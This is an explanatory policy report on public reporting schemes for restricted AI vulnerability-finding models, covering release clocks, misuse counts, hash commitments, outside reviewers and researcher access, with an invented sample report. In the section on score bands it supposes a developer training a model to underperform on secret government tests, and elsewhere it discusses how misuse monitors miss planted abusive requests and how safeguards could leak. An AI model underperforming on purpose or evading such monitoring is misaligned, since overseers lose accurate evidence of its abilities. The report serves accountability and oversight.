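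According to the system card, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview sorts suspicious requests into three groups. The most serious covers activities such as building computer worms, where Anthropic expects hardly any innocent requests. The second covers exploit development, and the third covers ordinary work such as looking for flaws. Anthropic decided not to block any of these requests, because it had vetted the partners and they needed to do such work. A count of requests in the most serious group would be good evidence of how well the vetting worked. Anthropic probably has that count, but neither state's law requires the company to publish it.

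## Which forms of public reporting could narrow the gap without helping attackers?

A developer could voluntarily publish misuse counts and other missing figures through structured public reporting. It would report a fixed set of items on a fixed schedule, with stated rules for what it may withhold and for how long. Such a scheme could draw on seven mechanisms, which differ widely in cost and risk.

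### Release clocks

With a release clock, the developer lists what it is withholding and gives a reason and a date for each item. On that date, it either publishes the item or explains the delay and sets a new date. Disclosure of software flaws already follows similar deadlines. For evidence about a model's abilities, the developer could follow OpenAI's example with GPT-2 and promise to review its decision after six months. Commercial secrets could have a longer limit, perhaps two years.

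An attacker gains nothing from knowing when a flaw's details will be published. The danger comes if the flaw is still unfixed on that date, because everyone can then read them.

Developers can get around a disclosure deadline by adding exceptions, because with enough rules they can nearly always point to one they kept. In June, Garrity found that Anthropic had committed in its policy to releasing details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but elsewhere in the policy had committed to waiting 45 days after a patch. The policy also allowed 14-day extensions and let Anthropic change any deadline in extenuating circumstances.

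Outsiders can check whether a company meets its disclosure deadlines if the list of withheld items is public. Anthropic has tried this for software flaws and has missed some of its deadlines. It is due to start publishing the overdue flaws on 1 January 2027, according to 凤凰网.

A developer could also encrypt its flaw reports so that they unlock automatically on a set date. An experimental service already offers this, but so far only for made-up reports. This would stop anyone from quietly letting a disclosure deadline pass, but the details would become public on schedule even if a fix had failed the day before.

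### Counts with denominators

Every quarter, a developer could publish how many searches its model ran, how many possible flaws the model reported, how many of these were checked by people, and how many turned out to be real, false or already known. It could also publish how many suspicious requests it received, how many its staff reviewed and how many were confirmed as misuse.

A figure without its denominator can mislead readers. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. But it was one of a thousand searches of OpenBSD, which together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The researchers couldn't have known in advance which search would succeed, so a reader who saw only the $50 would have badly underestimated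 the cost of finding such a flaw.

Large totals tell an attacker almost nothing, though small ones can give things away.

A developer can game counts by choosing which cases to check. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked for Anthropic, but those covered only about 17% of the possible flaws. The review process gives priority to flaws that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 83%. Also checking a random sample would solve this problem. Misuse counts are even easier to game, because a company that looks less carefully finds fewer cases. An outside reviewer could test the company's monitoring by planting fake abusive requests and counting how many it catches.

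Outsiders can check some counts against CVE records, and maintainers know how many of the reports they received were useful. Only someone with access to the developer's logs can check the misuse figures.

Anthropic already publishes counts for open-source flaws, though not for misuse, and they have been useful. In April, people doubted whether its sample of 198 severity ratings was typical. The dashboard now covers 1,868 ratings, and outside firms agreed exactly with 88.0% of them, almost the same share as before. This suggests that the April sample was not chosen to make the model look good, though it doesn't settle whether the ratings are right, since maintainers have rated many of the flaws lower. Partners could also publish their own counts, now that Anthropic has loosened their confidentiality agreements.

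Published counts need a log of corrections because their definitions change. Three of the dashboard's totals fell from October to November, and Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting findings that duplicated its own, along with some that it had withdrawn. Companies' safety policies have often lacked such a log. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, and that without change logs outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible revision or a retreat from a commitment.

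### Score bands from secret tests

A tester who needs to keep the tasks secret could publish a range instead of an exact score, for example "solved between 25% and 50% of the tasks". The report would also give the model's version, the number of tasks and a general description of what they measure.

Publishing a range instead of an exact score often loses little information. Suppose a model solves 15 of 40 tasks, or 37.5%. The 95% interval for its true success rate is about 23% to 54%, which is wider than the published range, so the exact score would look more precise than the test allows.

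An attacker could learn from a published capability band roughly how strong the model is, but not how to carry out an attack. The developer's advertising usually reveals the model's rough strength anyway.

A developer that wants to avoid a government review could train its model to do badly on tasks like those in the test. To catch this, the tester needs to replace some of the tasks regularly and compare the model's scores on old and new ones. A developer that wants to impress security firms might submit several versions of its model and announce only the best band. The tester can prevent this by publishing a band for every version it receives.

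A second tester with access to the same tasks could check the result, as when the British and American government testers jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the testers published that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, based on only 41 tasks. They also published that it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Publishing a score band for each named American model would have revealed less about any one of them than the testers revealed about Kimi K3.

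The nearest thing to a band for a restricted model is a developer's own rating, such as OpenAI's "Critical".

### Cryptographic commitments

A developer could publish a hash of any document, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws. The developer runs the text through a fixed calculation, called a hash function, and publishes the resulting code. When it later publishes the text, anyone can repeat the calculation to check whether the codes match.

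A toy version can be calculated by hand. The developer numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts with a total of 7. For each letter of a word, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the letter's number and keeps the last three digits. DOOR gives 221, then 866, 861 and finally 709. The developer publishes 709 in April and reveals "DOOR" in August. If it claimed then that the word was GATE, readers would calculate 770 and know the claim was false.

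The toy version is too weak for real use because it has only 1,000 possible codes. About 457 four-letter combinations share each code, so a dishonest developer could easily find another that gives 709. SHA-3-224, the function Anthropic used in April, has 2²²⁴ possible codes, a number with 68 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code, or to work back from a code to a document.

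A hash alone does not hide a short, guessable statement. If a developer published the hash of "17 misuse cases", anyone could hash "1 misuse case", "2 misuse cases" and so on until the result matched the published hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, then revealing the number later along with the text.

In April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of unreleased documents covering, among other things, browser exploits, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography software. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. That meant 20 August at the latest for anything they had reported by launch day, but the list of hashes gives no reporting dates, so readers couldn't tell when each document was due.

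In May, Anthropic began a much larger ledger of hashes. Each hash is computed from a standard document that gives a flaw's location, its severity, the steps to reproduce it and a second hash of the code that demonstrates it. When Anthropic reveals a flaw, it normally publishes this document so that anyone can check it against the hash in the ledger. Until then, an attacker can learn from the ledger how many flaws Anthropic has listed and roughly how serious many of them are, but not where they are.

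A developer could cheat by committing to thousands of doubtful findings and later revealing only the good ones. Anthropic's rules make this visible, because the company never removes a hash and marks withdrawn findings as withdrawn. But the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance. A sceptic can therefore rely only on the date when someone outside the company saved a copy of the ledger.

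A hash also doesn't prove that the document is true. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Once Anthropic reveals a finding, programmers can test whether the flaw was real, but they can't tell from the hash how much help the model had in finding it.

Government testers could use the same method for secret tests. If a tester published a hash of its tasks before testing a model and the tasks themselves after retiring the test, outsiders could confirm that the tester had not swapped hard tasks for easy ones.

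### A reviewer's statement and a log of redactions

An outside reviewer could read the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, along with a log of the developer's redactions. For each one, the log would give the topic, the reason, a date for reconsidering it, and whether the reviewer agreed it was necessary. METR's November assessment of Anthropic came fairly close to this, since METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and what that evidence was generally about.

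The log's headings could help an attacker if they were too specific. "Unfixed flaw in a payment system" is probably safe, but naming the system would not be.

A developer can game the review by choosing a lenient reviewer, blocking an unwelcome statement, or describing a commercial secret as a security risk. The reviewer can help counter false security claims by stating whether it agrees with them. To prevent the other two problems, someone else must choose the reviewer, and the developer must have no veto over the reviewer's conclusion.

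Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes reviewers of this kind for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term contracts. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

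The centres have secure buildings and expert staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. This is an advantage over private evaluators, who may need a developer's goodwill to get access again. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would choose the assessors and already pays many of them. The assessors would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Their reviews would also take up some of the government's 30 days with a new model. Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts.

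Liu's plan could correct errors inside the government without telling the public anything. To narrow the public's information gap, the assessors would also have to publish a short statement, with a log of what they left out.

### Access for researchers who are free to publish

Researchers can test a developer's claims much more directly if they can use the restricted model themselves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides such access into three levels.

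| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to it and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some of its inner workings, such as how likely it considered each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine it fully and train it further | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

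The information given to testers can include details of the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. Testers with little of this information see only how the model does on the tasks they chose, while more information lets them look for dangers that the developer missed. Charnock and colleagues argue that better access makes testers less likely to overlook a dangerous ability or exaggerate one.

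They also want testers to have enough time, and to keep access to the same version after newer ones come out. AISI and the testing group Apollo had less than a week with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lasting access to one version would let researchers repeat each other's tests, prevent a developer from publishing only its best runs, and help avoid confusion like that over versions of Mythos Preview.

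Of the seven mechanisms, this one could help attackers most. A dishonest tester could use the model to attack somebody, and one who knew how the safeguards worked could leak a way around them. Testers who work for several companies might carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest a controlled interface so that nobody can copy the model, temporary accounts, logs of everything testers do, and supervised reading rooms for the most sensitive documents. They think a leak is unlikely and that these measures could probably prevent one.

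They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often pay for outside assessments that no law requires. That doesn't quite follow, because a company that offers a week of limited access has shown only that this much access suits it. A month of full access costs more and is more likely to embarrass the company, which may be why few testers get it.

Developers could game researcher access by approving only friendly researchers, supplying a weakened model or allowing too little time. The right to publish matters just as much. A contract could give the developer 30 days to ask researchers to remove unfixed flaws and working attack methods from a report, without letting it ask them to remove conclusions it dislikes. Other researchers with the same access could then check the results.

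AISI's published tests come closest to this so far, but AISI is a government body, and independent researchers still have no comparable route.

### Published criteria for partners

The developer, or the government where it helps choose who gets access, could publish the conditions for access and then report how many applicants met them and why it refused the others. Liu proposes that NIST write such criteria for trusted partners under the executive order, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means they would depend on what an organisation does, such as running a water supply, rather than on its size or contacts.

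A criminal could use the criteria to design a convincing false application. Conditions that are hard to fake reduce this risk. For example, acquiring the authority to issue CVE numbers is much harder than registering a company with "security" in its name. The developer can also keep some of its fraud checks secret.

Developers can make access criteria meaningless by wording them vaguely or by keeping the right to refuse anyone. Some discretion is necessary, since an applicant may meet every criterion and still look suspicious. But if a developer reported that it had refused 40% of the applicants who met its criteria, readers would know that it often refused applicants for reasons outside those criteria. Rejected applicants are well placed to check whether a developer followed its criteria, because they know what they submitted.

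Anthropic has disclosed the most, publishing its conditions for some access tiers but no figures on applicants. In October, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company had merged Glasswing into the same tiers.

The table compares the seven mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Question it helps to answer | What an attacker gains | Easiest way to game it | Use so far with restricted models |
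|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release clock | When will this become public? | Details of any flaw still open at the deadline | Many exceptions | Anthropic, for software flaws |
| Counts | How often is the model right, and how often do people abuse it? | Clues from small numbers | Choosing which cases to check | Anthropic, for open-source flaws but not misuse |
| Score band | Roughly how capable is the model? | Very little | Training the model to score low | Only developers' own ratings |
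| Hash | Did the developer have this document by that date? | Almost nothing | Revealing only the successes | Anthropic |
| Reviewer's statement | Does someone who saw the evidence agree? | Clues from careless headings | Choosing a mild reviewer | METR at Anthropic |
| Research access | Can somebody else repeat the result? | Possibly a great deal, if access leaks | Too little time, or a weakened model | AISI, but few others |
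| Partner criteria | Who gets in, and why? | Help with a false application | Vague conditions | Anthropic, for some tiers |

### A specimen report

The report below combines most of these mechanisms. The program, called Harbour, and all the numbers are invented.

| Harbour, April to June 2027 | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Model version | Harbour 2, unchanged since February |
| Result of a secret outside test | 50% to 75% of 40 tasks |
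| Applications decided | 140, of which 52 accepted |
| Most common reason for refusal | 47 applicants could not show that they maintained the software they wanted to search |
| Searches run | 20,000 |
| Possible flaws raised | 4,000 |
| Random sample checked | 400, of which 300 real |
| Others checked, most serious first | 600, of which 540 real |
| Flaws reported from January to March | 500 |
| Outcome for those 500 after 90 days | 410 fixed, 60 published without a fix, 30 given more time |
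| Most serious misuse alerts | 260, all reviewed by staff |
| Confirmed misuse | Fewer than 5 cases |
| Fake abusive requests planted by the reviewer | 50, of which the monitoring caught 42 |
| Redactions in the reviewer's statement | 12, of which the reviewer accepted 10 |
| Corrections to the last report | 14 duplicates removed from the count of reported flaws |

The model was right in 75% of the random sample, so a reader could estimate that about 3,000 of the 4,000 possible flaws it reported were real, give or take 200. The developer could have advertised the 90% accuracy in the serious group or the 84% across all 1,000 checks, but either figure would have been misleading, though true. Software makers fixed 82% of the flaws within 90 days. The program accepted 37% of applicants, and a rejected applicant could see whether the reason for its rejection was common.

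The monitoring caught 84% of the planted requests. The test used only 50 requests, so the true detection rate could be from about 71% to 93%, and the monitoring may miss more than a quarter of similar abuse. Real attackers probably hide better than the reviewer did, so a reported figure of "fewer than 5 cases" doesn't prove that misuse was rare.

The report would leave some questions unanswered. It sensibly doesn't name the products that still have open flaws. It also can't show whether hospitals have installed the 410 fixes, or how many flaws the model missed, because nobody knows the true total. The test result would give readers only a very rough idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. Readers would also have to trust any of the developer's figures that the reviewer or the public record couldn't confirm.

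### What reporting costs

The most obvious drawback of public reporting is that it takes skilled staff time that could go into confirming more flaws, and Anthropic is already short of people to check findings. Garrity calculated in June that at its pace until then, the company would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog to maintainers. But good statistics don't need many hours, since a random sample of 400 would have taken about 6% of the reviews that outside firms had done for Anthropic by November. Research access takes far more staff time, because somebody has to set up secure accounts and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with testers and using standard terms, so that each test doesn't start with a new negotiation.

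Companies also worry that their public reports could be used against them in court. Suppose criminals break into a hospital through a flaw that an AI developer had confirmed four months earlier but had not yet reported to the software's maker. The hospital's lawyers could use the developer's public ledger as evidence. A developer that publishes nothing avoids this risk, so the law could penalize openness. Legislators could bar the use of honest reports in court, but too broad a protection would also shield companies that had handled a flaw carelessly.

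People will misread some of the numbers. When Anthropic's dashboard opened in May, it listed 1,596 vulnerabilities as "disclosed." Many readers would take that to mean published, but it meant reported to maintainers, as a message in Openwall's archive points out. VulnCheck misread the count of duplicates, which Anthropic defines on a separate page. Putting a definition next to each number would prevent some of these mistakes, and misreadings are easier to correct when the figures are public.

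Small counts need the most care. If a report mentions one unfixed flaw in "a phone operating system", attackers have only a few products to search. The developer can combine categories until each covers at least five makers. Replacing a small number with "fewer than 5" also helps, but only if readers can't recover the number by subtraction. If the Harbour report added that staff had cleared 257 of the 260 alerts, anyone could work out that the other three were confirmed or still open.

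Even a report of zero confirmed misuse cases can help an attacker. Someone who abused the model in May and then read that the developer had confirmed no misuse that quarter would know that nobody had noticed. Reporting "fewer than 5" would leave this person unsure, because the count could be anywhere from zero to four.

A developer that reports alone also faces scrutiny that its competitors avoid. Critics used Anthropic's ledger to accuse the company of failure, but they can't calculate OpenAI's rate of fixes because OpenAI has published no comparable ledger. A common format for all developers would remove much of this disadvantage. Developers would also find it harder to justify not reporting, because the rules would state what they may withhold and for how long. Outsiders would then think worse of developers that stayed silent, so even those with mediocre safeguards would gain by publishing.
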